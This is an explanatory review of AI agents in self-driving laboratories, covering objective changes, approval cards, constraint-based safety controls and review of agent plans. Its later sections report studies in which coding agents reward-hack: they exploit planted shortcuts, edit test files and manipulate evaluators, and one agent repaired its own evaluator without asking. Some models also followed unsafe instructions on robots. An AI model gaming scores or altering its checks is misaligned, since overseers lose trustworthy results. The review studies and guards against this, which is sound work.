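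The group has so far tested the method only in simulation, on alloys of five metals, with a fixed formula in place of the person. They ran the simulation 30 times, for 40 rounds each, and most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. The chosen alloy had a strength of 206.6 MPa, just past the 200 MPa above which extra strength added almost nothing to the formula's score. That is a sensible compromise that simply maximising strength would have missed. But the preferences never changed during the test, so it doesn't show how well the method works when people change their minds, which is the main reason for wanting it.

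The method also takes more work than using a fixed score. Each formulation is a separate optimisation problem, which in a physical laboratory could mean a series of experiments. In the early rounds, the software proposed many formulations that had no solution. People also have to supply the comparisons. Judging every pair among 40 alloys would take 780 decisions, although a rough ranking would take far fewer.

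Some researchers would have AI agents revise the objective. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) argues that this is worth trying because fixed objectives encourage metric exploitation. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) describes an agent that uses recent results to write new proxy objectives during a computational search. This saves people time, but the new objectives may have their own flaws, as could La Agente Óptima's edits to its evaluator.

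### Choosing experiments for what they teach

Sometimes scientists want to understand a material and have nothing in particular to maximise. Carbone, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible formulation of value for experiment interpretation and design*, consulted staff and users at an X-ray facility about which measurements they find worth making. The answer was roughly that measurements are most valuable where a small change in conditions makes a big difference. The group wrote this as a formula:

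U(xᵢ) = Σⱼ g(yᵢ, yⱼ) × exp[−h(xᵢ, xⱼ)² / 2m²]

The value U of a measurement is a sum over all the other measurements. In each term, g is how much the two readings differ, h is how far apart their conditions are, and m is the distance to the nearest measurement. Suppose a chemist records X-ray patterns at 100, 110 and 120 °C. The first two are identical, and the third differs from both by 10 units. The values are about 1.4, 6.1 and 7.4, so the software will tend to measure next around 110 to 120 °C, where the material changes.

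In two simulated studies, this approach mapped the materials with about a tenth of the error of an evenly spaced grid that used the same number of measurements. It did less well on barium titanate, a crystal that changes structure as it warms. The changes look gradual in that kind of X-ray data, and the grid recovered the mixture of structures at least as well.

Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can overvalue noisy regions, because noisy readings differ from their neighbours even when the material doesn't change. The software still maximises U, so a search can exploit it like any other objective. A good map may also contain no good product. A laboratory that had spent two years mapping how plastic tubes collapse would know a lot about collapse but might never have printed Willow.

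A single campaign can pursue both aims. For 950 of Boston's valid results, the software picked the part whose score it was least able to predict. Most of these results came early, before the team settled on efficiency as its objective.

### Changing the objective after seeing the results

The obvious objection to all this is that people who choose a measure after seeing the results can choose the one that makes them look good. Suppose a laboratory tries five unrelated measures, and each has a 5% chance of giving an impressive result by luck. The chance that at least one does is

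1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Lowering a requirement can have the same effect. In the tungsten campaign, an alloy with a strength of 45 MPa would have failed the requirement for the second batch and met the one for the third. The team had a reason for the change, but a reader who saw only the final requirement would not know that the alloy would have failed the earlier one.

The Boston team's final measure is open to this complaint, since each part is scored at whatever threshold suits it best, and the software finds that threshold after the test. A helmet designer can't choose the threshold, because it depends on how much force a skull will tolerate. In the team's defence, energy-absorbing efficiency was an established measure, and Snapp calculated it for earlier materials from their published curves where necessary, so balsa and plastic foam were scored just as generously. The team also recorded the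 threshold along with the efficiency, so a designer can look for parts that suit a particular use.

Leaving out results can also make an outcome look better than it is, and nearly half of the experiments did not count as valid. The thesis gives rules for validity based on mass, height and the press's force limit. None of them depends on efficiency, which makes it much harder to discard disappointing parts selectively.

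The best reply to the objection is to log every change, then make and test new copies of the winner. Snapp's list of rules shows each objective the software pursued and how many valid results it produced, and the group released its data, so a sceptic can rescore the campaign with another measure. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for records that others can audit and rerun. Testing new copies guards against a lucky result, as Palm's repeats showed, but not against a badly chosen measure.

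Snapp and colleagues defend having no advance rules, arguing that a rigid scheme would have stopped people from responding to unexpected problems. The heated print beds support this argument, since nobody would have thought to list that fault beforehand. But a laboratory can leave people free to intervene and still set the procedure for doing so in advance. It could require them to write down the reason for a change and the effect they expect, rescore the old data, and freeze the objective before the confirmation runs.

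Even then, the confirmation covers only what the press measures. Boston's press took several minutes to flatten a part, but a bicycle crash lasts a fraction of a second. Snapp later dropped weights on six designs made of a rubbery plastic. The slow tests had correctly ranked the designs by the impact speed at which each worked best, but they underestimated that speed for all six.

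## Physical limits and approval rules around a laboratory agent

The Boston team deliberately set no advance rules for when people could intervene. A laboratory agent that runs instruments overnight needs firmer arrangements, because it can act when nobody is there to notice a mistake. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) describes one such arrangement at the University of Toronto. The agent there chooses which samples to measure, but only within a campaign that a researcher has approved.

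The instrument separates compounds by liquid chromatography, then uses mass spectrometry to turn them into ions and measure each ion's mass relative to its charge. Each measurement uses one injection, a tiny volume of liquid from one well of a plastic plate.

### One approval for a whole campaign

The researcher explains what the campaign is for, and the agent drafts its limits: the objective and how to score it, the instrument method, the volume and maximum number of injections, and the wells it may sample. The draft appears on an approval card, and the campaign can't start until the researcher approves it. A separate switch controls whether the agent may start runs by itself.

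After that, the agent picks wells, interprets results and repeats doubtful measurements without asking again. The researcher once sent no messages for 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

The agent can't approve its own campaign, sample a well that isn't on the card, exceed the injection limit, delete records or alter the log of its own actions. The researcher can switch off its access, cancel its current turn, or press an emergency stop that blocks new requests until someone releases it. The emergency stop doesn't interrupt an injection that has already begun, which is harmless for a seven-minute chromatography run. An overheating reactor would need a stop that acts on the equipment.

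### The path of one request

If the agent asks to measure well E4, software on the laboratory's server checks that the emergency stop is off, that E4 is on the approved list and not already in the queue, that injections remain, and that the method matches the approved one. Another service confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the researcher's project, and opens a measurement record. A program on the instrument's own computer then reserves the instrument, checks the method against its own list, and checks that the queue has room. If any check fails, the agent receives an error message with the reason.

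When the measurement finishes, a background program copies the data file, updates the campaign's record and wakes the agent. The agent works from these saved records rather than the earlier conversation, so it can continue after a restart. The log keeps every action in order, with the exact request and result, alongside the raw data.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main record of the campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

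| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

None of these requests was dangerous, and the agent changed its approach after each refusal. This is good evidence that the checks catch ordinary mistakes, but little evidence of how well they would work against an agent that was trying to get around them. Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign.

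Only one limit was relaxed, at the researcher's request. About 20 minutes after approving a maximum of 20 injections, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the maximum to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went into the campaign record without passing through the approval step. The campaign then used exactly 20 injections. Another 12, including 11 single measurements made before the approval, were outside the campaign and didn't count towards its limit. Such a limit is much more useful if it covers every way of using the instrument and if people can change it within the approval process.

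### The oxidant screen

The goal of the campaign was to find the best way to turn p-toluidine, a simple aromatic compound, into the dye 4,4′-dimethylazobenzene. The agent proposed 24 conditions (six oxidants or oxidant mixtures at four amounts each) and four controls. Chemists reviewed the design and prepared the plate by hand.

The choice of score mattered because two of the mixtures used up almost all the starting material but made little dye. Both contained hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. An agent told to maximise the share of starting material consumed would have picked one of them without breaking any of its limits.

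Potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant. Its best well, E4, gave about 30% of the possible yield, and the best wells of the next three oxidants gave 7 to 8% as much dye as E4. The measurement uncertainty of about 13% was too large to rank those three. Even permanganate's worst well gave three times as much dye as any other oxidant's best, so the choice of oxidant looks safe. The best amount is less certain, because each amount had only one well and the response did not rise steadily. As the amount doubled from one well to the next, the response went from 30 to 78 to 27 to 100% of E4's.

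The agent flagged wells B2 and C4 as possible failed transfers because neither showed a peak for acetanilide, which the chemists had added in equal quantity to every well as an internal standard. A program that didn't check for this peak could have recorded both wells as making no dye, much as the program on RAISE recorded unreadable droplets as 180°. Organic chemists agreed with the agent's diagnosis. The researcher later asked for both wells again, but the software refused when the agent resubmitted B2 because someone was operating the instrument directly. The campaign ended with usable data from 26 of the 28 wells.

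The group measured the peaks again in the instrument maker's own software and also found permanganate far ahead and E4 first. This check used the same chromatograms, so it tested the agent's calculations but not the samples or the identity of the product. To confirm the identity, the group made the dye separately and showed that it behaved the same way in the instrument.

### Replays under small budgets

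Because the researcher had asked for every well, the physical campaign couldn't show whether the agent makes good choices when injections are scarce. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, against a simulated instrument that returned the stored data for whichever well the agent picked. They ran 23 of these replays.

| Maximum injections | Replays that identified E4 as best | Chance that random picks would include E4 |
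|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 4% |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |

All the replays with larger budgets succeeded too. The agent typically reached E4 at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 injections in random order.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that random picking is easy to beat. A simple fixed rule would measure all six oxidants at one amount, then try the best one at the other three amounts. On the published results, this rule finds E4 within nine injections, whichever amount it starts with. The replays show that the agent can work sensibly within a small budget, but not that a language model was necessary.

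The injection budget also changed how the agent searched. In the single replay with 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in order and didn't reach E4 until the 21st injection. A smaller budget may therefore suit a researcher who wants a quick answer, although one replay is weak evidence for that.

### Limits written as constraints

The Toronto checks decide whether a request may reach the instrument. They don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous, and Liu and colleagues describe them as "operational rather than chemical". Zhang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SDL*, a proposal from February 2026, would add physical limits. They borrow the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving vehicles, where it means the stated set of conditions within which an autonomous system may run. A car's domain might be motorways in dry weather. A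 laboratory's domain is a set of constraints:

C = { x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i }

Here x is the state of the laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, robot positions and stocks of chemicals. Each cᵢ is one constraint, and the laboratory satisfies it when the value is zero or below. For a reactor that must not exceed 100 °C or 80% of its vessel's bursting pressure, the constraints are

c₁ = T − 100 and c₂ = P − 0.8 × P(burst)

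At 95 °C and half the bursting pressure, both values are negative, so the reactor is inside its domain. At 101 °C, c₁ is 1, so the reactor is outside it at any pressure. Other constraints could forbid contact between incompatible chemicals or cap the concentration of vapour in the air.

### Trimming an unsafe command

A constraint on temperature alone says nothing about a reactor that is at 95 °C and heating fast. For that, Zhang and colleagues use a control barrier function, which measures the distance to a limit and restricts how quickly the system may use it up. For temperature the function is

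h = T(max) − T

and the rule is

dT/dt ≤ γ × (T(max) − T)

The rate constant γ sets how cautious the rule is. Suppose the limit is 100 °C, the reactor is at 95 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute. The fastest permitted rise is

0.1 × (100 − 95) = 0.5 °C per minute

If the agent asks for 2 °C per minute, the controller cuts the request to 0.5. In general it looks for the permitted command u that is closest to the agent's command, by minimising

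(u − u(agent))²

The same request would pass unchanged at 70 °C, where the rule allows 3 °C per minute. The rule reduces the requested rate only above 80 °C. A reactor that always heated as fast as the rule allowed would go from 95 °C to 98.2 °C in ten minutes and approach 100 °C without reaching it. Without the rule, heating at a steady 2 °C per minute would take it from 95 °C to 100 °C in two and a half minutes.

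The guarantee holds only if the equipment can carry out what the rule requires. If the reaction heats the mixture by 3 °C per minute and full cooling removes only 2, the temperature rises by 1 °C per minute and no command can reduce that to 0.5. The mathematics in *Safe-SDL* requires that a safe command always exists, so engineers would have to establish this for each reaction before relying on the rule. The rule also uses the measured temperature, so if a probe read 5 °C too low, the rule would let the reactor approach 105 °C.

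### From request to execution

Barrier functions act continuously, but an agent sends separate commands. Zhang and colleagues propose passing each command through a sequence called CRUTD (create, read, undergo, test and do). Their example is an agent that tries to add a catalyst all at once.

The software records the request and the agent's reasoning. It then reads the sensors and reserves the equipment so that no other program can interfere. A digital twin simulates the request and predicts a jump to more than 300 °C. The test step compares the whole predicted path with the constraints, because a reaction can start and finish at a safe temperature and still overheat in between. The request fails, so the agent proposes a revised plan that adds the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The new plan passes, and the equipment runs the experiment. A final step confirms that the result matches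 the target.

If a command fails, the system must not try again until someone has acknowledged the failure and found its cause. This rule makes sense for a predicted explosion, but a laboratory that applied it to every unreadable peak would lose the automatic retries that rescued two of the best recipes on RoboChem-Flex.

Zhang and colleagues ran no new trials of the framework. They present the catalyst example as a documented intervention on an existing platform, UniLabOS, but don't identify the reaction or the reactor in their timeline. Barrier functions are an established method in robotics, so there is little doubt about the mathematics. It is still untested whether a laboratory can write down the right constraints, and whether its simulations predict chemistry well enough to enforce them.

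### What language models know about laboratory hazards

Zhang and colleagues argue for limits outside the language model because models are unreliable judges of danger. Much of their evidence comes from *LabSafety Bench*, a benchmark by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), who updated it for journal publication in January 2026. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. For each scenario, models have to identify the hazards and predict what would happen if something went wrong.

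The current version covers 19 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and several Llama, Mistral and Vicuna models. The newest date from early 2025.

| Test | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | GPT-4o | 86.55% |
| Multiple choice with images | GPT-4o | 84.96% |
| Identifying hazards in a scenario | GPT-4o-mini | 67.85% |
| Predicting consequences in a scenario | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.85% |

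Models were better at naming common hazards (70% on average) than at spotting ways people might misuse the equipment (53%). GPT-4o-mini had the highest hazard score partly because it wrote longer lists, which gave it more chances to match the expected answers. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number of hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini overtook it.

Looking up reference material didn't reliably help either. Zhou and colleagues found that a standard retrieval system, which finds relevant documents and gives them to the model, often lowered performance. R&D World reports mixed results from retrieval in AutoLabs, a system that plans chemistry experiments.

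These models are well behind current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what a laboratory agent knows today. But gaps in knowledge are not the only reason for outside limits. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark of 33 models that also work with images, found that good multiple-choice scores did not imply safe behaviour in laboratory settings, and that models consistently underestimated severe hazards. More recent evidence is second-hand. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions.

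### Plans checked in simulation

Two systems from October 2026 put some of these ideas into practice. Bai and colleagues describe a self-building laboratory that uses GPT-6 Astra to write robot programs and design missing parts of a laboratory. In its main demonstration, the laboratory made cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow, in a 96-well plate.

After a person approved the plan, the system wrote 236 commands for the liquid-handling robot and ran them in a simulator. It recorded the command file's hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. The robot's control software would reject any altered version. A robot arm then moved the plate between machines in 19 stages. Speed limits applied throughout, unexpected contact triggered a protective stop, and an operator could halt everything from a separate interface.

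*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google system that builds on *Safe-SDL*. VERID keeps a digital twin of the robot's workspace, including the volume in every well and the supply of pipette tips. Every block of commands has to run in the twin before it can reach the robot. In supervised runs, an operator also had to approve the script, and the approval applied only to the version that had passed.

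The group tested VERID with food dye and water, which kept the chemistry simple. In one test the agent, a preview version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough. The twin rejected the move because the tips span 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long. The agent mixed the dye with seven tips instead, and the new plan passed.

The replacement plan then spoiled the measurements. The seven wet tips carried about 41% more dye into the wells than intended, while the dry eighth tip delivered the right amount but appeared faulty. The agent worked this out by leaving a different tip dry, which made that tip appear faulty instead.

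In another test, each step of a series was supposed to halve the concentration of dye, but the robot diluted most of the dyes by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 per step. At a factor of 1.5, eleven steps would leave the last well about 24 times too concentrated. The agent suspected poor mixing, and the operator found the full explanation by watching video of the wells from the side. The pipette had been working at the very bottom of each well, where dense dye collected. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and changed how it mixed, the factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

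VERID's twin checks volumes and geometry, and both faulty plans were correct on those points. Like the schema that checked GPT-5's plate designs, the twin could reject an impossible plan but not a possible plan that gave wrong results. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their collision checks are similarly limited to the shapes in the model and that chemical hazards need separate checks.

The evidence for these controls is uneven:

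| Control | System | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permission, queue and injection limits | Toronto chromatography agent | Stopped or deferred 12 requests in a physical campaign |
| Emergency stop | Toronto chromatography agent | Built, but not used in the campaign |
| Temperature barrier and CRUTD sequence | *Safe-SDL* | Proposed, with no new trials |
| Mandatory simulation | VERID | Rejected an impossible movement, but passed two plans that gave wrong results |
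| Frozen commands, speed and force limits | Self-building laboratory | In force during a physical experiment |

### A wrong product within every limit

A laboratory can follow all of these rules and still misidentify what is in the flask. *Safe-SDL* describes a case from earlier literature in which an automated synthesis made its target along with an unexpected ring-shaped by-product. The two had the same mass-to-charge ratio, so the mass spectrometer didn't distinguish them. The system treated the signal as success and continued to the next steps, which produced a complex mixture.

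The CRUTD sequence would probably have let this through. The request would have been valid, the simulation would have predicted the intended reaction, and the temperature and pressure would have stayed within range. The final confirmation would have found that the measured mass matched the target's. A technician's check of the starting vials, like the one on RoboChem-Flex, wouldn't have caught the problem, because the by-product formed later.

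The Toronto campaign could have had the same problem. The agent identified the dye partly by an ion with a mass-to-charge ratio of 211, which any compound with the formula C₁₄H₁₄N₂ would also produce. It also had other evidence, including the ultraviolet spectrum, but the strongest confirmation came from a sample the chemists made separately. None of the 12 refusals concerned the product's identity. In the quantum-dot experiment, the frozen file guaranteed that the robot received the approved commands, but the evidence for the product was a growing band of fluorescence, which Bai and colleagues appropriately describe only as consistent with quantum dots.

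Misidentification can also undermine the safety limits. A rule against mixing incompatible chemicals works only if the software has a correct record of which chemicals are present. If a flask of compound B is recorded as compound A, the software will look up A, find no conflict and allow the next step.

Identity could become a constraint like any other, though. A laboratory might require at least a 95% probability that the product is the target before continuing:

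c = 0.95 − P(target | data) ≤ 0

In a hypothetical example, chemists think the target is three times as likely as a by-product of the same mass, a probability of 75%. A mass spectrum that fits both equally well doesn't change that probability, so the rule blocks the next step. If an NMR spectrum is then 50 times as likely from the target as from the by-product, the odds rise to 150 to 1, the probability is above 99%, and the laboratory can continue.

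The software can compare the target with a by-product only if someone has thought to list it. If the target is the only candidate, the software will give it a probability of 100% whatever the spectrum looks like. The A-Lab's published method had much the same weakness, because it described no competing fit without the target. It is much easier to set a fixed limit on temperature than on a compound's identity, because a thermometer can measure the distance to 100 °C without a list of alternatives.

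### Approving a plan nobody can follow

Human approval is supposed to catch some of what these checks miss, but Zhang and colleagues worry that it could become a "rubber-stamp function" as laboratories grow faster and more complicated. Bai and colleagues report that their agents already read documents and run code too quickly for people to inspect continuously.

In the quantum-dot experiment, a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of the 236 commands would need about 40 minutes to read them, and would still have the robot arm's movements to review. The operator approved a plan, and the system wrote and checked the commands. The hash shows that the file didn't change afterwards, but not that anyone understood it.

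An operator might read a script carefully and still miss a problem. In the faulty dilution test, the agent had kept the default pipetting height of 0 mm. An operator could have seen this in the script, but only someone who already knew that dye would collect at the bottom of the well would have recognized the problem. The operator on RAISE likewise approved ten experiments while a faulty scoring rule was in force.

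Liu and colleagues reduce the burden by asking a chemist to approve a campaign's limits instead of its individual steps. Their card lists the wells, the method, the objective and the maximum number of injections, and is short enough for a chemist to understand. But a mistake on the card affects everything that follows. If a chemist had approved the amount of starting material consumed as the score, the agent could have favoured the hypochlorite mixtures for the rest of the campaign with full permission.

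Bai and colleagues suggest that a system should show people its assumptions, any conflicting evidence and the consequences of a decision. For the dilution test, the system might display a note that the plan assumes complete mixing in every well and that nobody has tested this at 0 mm. A biologist could challenge that assumption without reading the code. According to R&D World, AutoLabs already does part of this by asking users to confirm ambiguous details before a person reviews the plan.

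Cong, a scientist quoted by the biotechnology magazine GEN, would give agents a simpler rule: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." An instruction like this works only if the agent obeys it. Software can enforce the rule more firmly by rejecting anything outside an approved file, as in the quantum-dot experiment. Neither approach helps if the protocol itself contains the mistake.

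*Safe-SDL* proposes giving a system more freedom, typically after hundreds of successful operations, and withdrawing that freedom after an incident. But a system with a true incident rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 operations without one. At the Boston laboratory's pace of 50 experiments a day, that rate would mean an incident every two days on average. The count also includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so a misidentified product could be recorded as a success.

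None of these papers reports a test of how often reviewers catch a bad plan. A laboratory could measure this by occasionally planting a known fault in a plan and blocking that plan from running. It would need a fair number of these tests, because a reviewer who caught 20 out of 20 planted faults might still miss about one in seven in the long run.

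## Which laboratory practices carry over to other AI agents

Agents that write software or run machine-learning experiments also work towards a score, such as the share of tests a program passes or the accuracy of a model's predictions. Like a yield in a laboratory, that score can fail to reflect what it was meant to measure. Some laboratory checks for this problem may therefore be useful for other agents, depending on what the checks caught in laboratories and whether other agents go wrong in the same way.

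### Nine faults compared

| Case | Objective | Faulty link | Did the fault draw the search? | Who caught it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromination at Merck | Product's area percent | A reagent broke down in the stock solution | No, the chemists fixed it first | Chemists | Before the run |
| Butylation | Yield | A by-product's peak overlapped the product's | No, software corrected the yield | Analysis program | During the run |
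| A-Lab | Target's share of the powder | Poor fits, and a rule that accepted disordered versions | Little sign of it | Outside chemists | After publication |
| RAISE | Contact angle near 65° | The program stored failures as 180° | It drove the search away from good mixtures | The agent (the rule) and an experimentalist (the camera) | During the run |
| Cell-free protein | Cost per gram | Small plates ranked the finalists differently from tubes | Unclear | The team | On retest |
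| Liverpool catalysts | Hydrogen produced | The detector had a ceiling | The search reached the ceiling and could not rank recipes above it | People reading chromatograms | During the run |
| Boston shapes | Efficiency at one threshold | The threshold penalised designs suited to other thresholds | It probably drove the search away from them | Engineers | During the run |
| Toronto dye | Amount of dye | Two wells probably gave the instrument no sample | No | The agent | During the run |
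| Simulated optics | Performance score | The score left out physical checks | Yes | Researchers with hidden correct answers | After the run |

The search clearly favoured false improvements only in the simulated optics. None of the nine cases gives good evidence that an agent knew a score was false and pursued it anyway.

People caught most of the faults, usually by looking at something other than the score. The table doesn't show how common such faults are, because it includes only those that somebody noticed and published.

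### Agents that took the shortcut

Evidence of deliberate gaming is stronger for agents that work with software and data. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents prediction problems, each with a planted shortcut. An agent repeatedly edited a program and scored it on a public test set until its time ran out. The researchers then scored the final program on hidden data where the shortcut did not work.

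In one problem, the samples came in groups, as if each of many devices had supplied several readings. The value to predict was

y = g(x) + b + noise

Here g(x) depends on measurements the agent could see, and b is a fixed offset for each device. The same devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so a program could recover b by looking up a device's earlier values, without learning anything that would help with a new device.

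Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A program that has learned g(x) perfectly will have a typical error of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, on any device. A program that looks up old values will have a typical error close to 1 on the public test but no lower than about 3.2 on new devices.

Prasad and colleagues planned 180 runs per agent, with ten versions of each combination of three problems, three dataset sizes and two sets of instructions. Two language models judged the runs and, on average, classified 57.1% as reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving its purpose. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%.

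Some of this looks deliberate. Half of the runs included instructions warning against shortcuts of this kind, yet the rate was only slightly lower with the warning (54.0%) than without it (60.2%). GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, falling from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose. Another language model read the transcripts of runs that both judges had classified as reward hacking. For six of the seven agents, it found signs in at least 88% of these runs that the agent was aware of the problem, such as naming the shortcut or questioning its own method.

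An agent that has read the warning, names the shortcut and uses it anyway is closer to deliberate gaming than anything in the table. But an agent can name a shortcut without recognising that it defeats the purpose, and DeepSeek V4 Pro often described the shortcut as a successful strategy. Newer models have come out since these tests, so the rates may not hold for current agents.

Gaming may be more common when agents control more of the work. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 models ordinary instructions on 38 tasks and found reward hacking in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, compared with 2.9% of attempts at narrow programming tasks. Open-ended research gives an agent more control over how it evaluates and reports its result, though the two kinds of task also differ in other ways. *Autoresearch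 with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that agents also tried to game the scoring on two earlier sets of machine-learning tasks, MLE-bench and RE-Bench.

### Controls and repeats

Before their campaign, the chemists at Merck ran the same conditions several times and found that the robot was delivering uneven amounts. A software team can test its evaluator in a similar way, by running it on a correct program, a program with a known mistake and a program that does nothing. If the evaluator passes the program that does nothing, the team needs to fix the evaluator before the agent starts.

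Controls have to cover the range of results that the search will eventually reach. Yeow and colleagues included control samples in every batch, but a control with moderate activity would give a normal reading even when the best recipes were saturating the detector. Similarly, an evaluator that scores simple programs correctly may fail on the unusual ones that an agent writes late in a search.

Repeating a test is less useful for software than for laboratory experiments. Each laboratory repeat has fresh random error, but a program run twice on the same data with the same random seed (the number that fixes its random choices) should give the same result. Google's AlphaEvolve improves programs by repeatedly rewriting them, and Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends fixed seeds for evaluating those programs. Fixed seeds give every candidate the same test, but repeating that test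 won't expose a lucky score. If a program with a true accuracy of 60% happens to score 65% with one seed, it will score 65% every time it runs with that seed. A useful repeat needs a new seed or new data, and the same guidance recommends checking the best programs on data kept out of the search.

### A second measurement and the raw record

Liu and colleagues checked the Toronto agent's results in two ways. With the instrument maker's software, the best wells of the next three oxidants came out at 7.4 to 8.2% of the top oxidant's response, close to the agent's own figures of 6.8 to 8.2%. But they needed a separately made sample of the dye to confirm what the product was.

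Asking another language model to read an agent's code resembles the check in the instrument maker's software, because it reuses the same material, but it can still work well. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set programming problems in which agents could easily write in the expected answers or edit the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both did some explicit reward hacking. The researchers looked for it with a language-model judge, tests the agents had not seen, and a check for changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the unseen tests added very little.

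That result probably depends on the type of cheating. An edited test file is easy to see in the record, but a program that looks up a device's earlier values may resemble ordinary data analysis. Testing that program on new data is a better check than rereading its code.

A checker needs more than the score. In Liverpool, GPT-5.1 received only peak areas, while the people who discovered the saturated detector were looking at the chromatograms. On RoboChem-Flex, the raw spectrum showed that a yield of zero was probably real. To check a research agent's work, a checker similarly needs its code, its individual predictions and a record of the files it opened, as well as its own summary. The judges in BaitBench had the final code, the record of files read and written, the calls to the evaluator and the recomputed scores. They agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, and the researchers checked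 their verdicts against human annotations.

### Failed runs

The 180° rule that Möller and colleagues describe recorded missing measurements as terrible ones. A software agent can make the same mistake by recording a crash or a lost connection as a score of zero, and may then abandon an approach it never tested. Google Cloud recommends that an evaluator return no value when a program contains forbidden commands. Recording the reason as well would let an agent retry after a lost connection but give up on a program that always runs out of memory.

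Including failed runs in a score can also make an agent look better than it is. Prasad and colleagues reran jobs that had failed because of connection problems with the model, but in 99 of Kimi K2.5's 178 judged runs, the agent recorded no experiments. Its reward-hacking rate was 20.8% with those runs included and 46.8% without them. The second rate is still the lowest of the seven, but only just below GPT-5.4's 50.0%. The researchers publish both rates, so readers can see that Kimi K2.5's overall rate was unusually low largely because it often recorded no experiments.

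### Confirmation under the conditions of use

The recipe behind GPT-5's headline cost was the most expensive of six finalists in small plates but the cheapest when retested in tubes. A software team can similarly retest the final program on new data, on the hardware it will use, and perhaps with a small group of users before anyone else relies on it.

BaitBench gives this practice its best support outside the laboratory. On the two problems scored by prediction error, the median error was 1.005 higher on the hidden data than on the public test in runs the judges labeled as reward hacking, and 0.012 higher in the others. The planted shortcuts should produce such a gap, but it does not independently confirm the judges' verdicts because they had seen the hidden scores.

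A small drop on the hidden data is normal. On those two problems, 72% of the runs that the judges cleared also did at least slightly worse on it. A team should therefore decide beforehand how large a drop will disqualify a program. It should also use the hidden data sparingly. If an agent learns its hidden score and tries again 20 times, it can pick the luckiest result, and that score is no longer a reliable check of how the program performs on unseen data.

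### Approvals, stop rules and logs

The Boston engineers changed their objective many times, but they logged the changes and could rescore old parts. La Agente Óptima repaired a broken evaluator without asking anyone. A software team could safeguard such repairs as a laboratory would, by rescoring stored results before a person approves the change. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* describes a simple arrangement in which the evaluation file is frozen and the agent edits a separate training file. Google Cloud would also hide the scoring code from the model.

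Somebody has to approve what the score measures as well as protect the evaluator, the program that calculates it. BaitBench's evaluator was read-only, but agents still gamed more than half of the runs because the flaw was in the public test data.

Limits need similar care. Many searches discourage rule-breaking by subtracting a penalty:

objective = score − w × penalty

If breaking a rule adds 10 points to the score and w × penalty subtracts only 5, the search still gains 5 points. Google Cloud suggests raising w substantially and, if that fails, telling the model that any solution that breaks the rule is invalid.

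BaitBench's warnings had only a weak effect, which suggests that software that rejects such a solution is safer than an instruction against it. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to assess whether each experiment was valid as they logged it. The agents gamed 56.3% of runs with this request and 55.6% without it.

Stop rules have less evidence behind them. On RoboChem-Flex, a rule to stop after five zero yields in a row missed an intermittent fault. Liu and colleagues have not tested a campaign in which a preset warning sign pauses the work for human review.

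Such rules should also cover results that are too good. A yield of 110% would make a chemist stop and look for an error. In one BaitBench problem, the labels were random coin flips, so no program could consistently beat 50% by legitimate means, and a score of 70% on a large test set should have stopped the run. Google Cloud suggests checking how long an evaluation takes, because a program that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answer. Real tasks rarely have such a clear upper limit, but a team can often say beforehand which results would be implausible.

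Complete logs were most useful in the A-Lab dispute, where Leeman and colleagues could test the claims because Szymanski and colleagues had released their refined patterns and structure files. A software agent's log should record every command, code version and score, including those from abandoned attempts, because a reader who sees only the best of 200 attempts cannot judge how much luck was involved.

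### Where the comparison fails

A conventional optimiser sends settings to an instrument and receives a number. It can exploit a badly calibrated detector but can't change the calibration. An agent with access to code may be able to change the program that scores it. Prasad and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which agents manipulated the evaluator in about half of the episodes.

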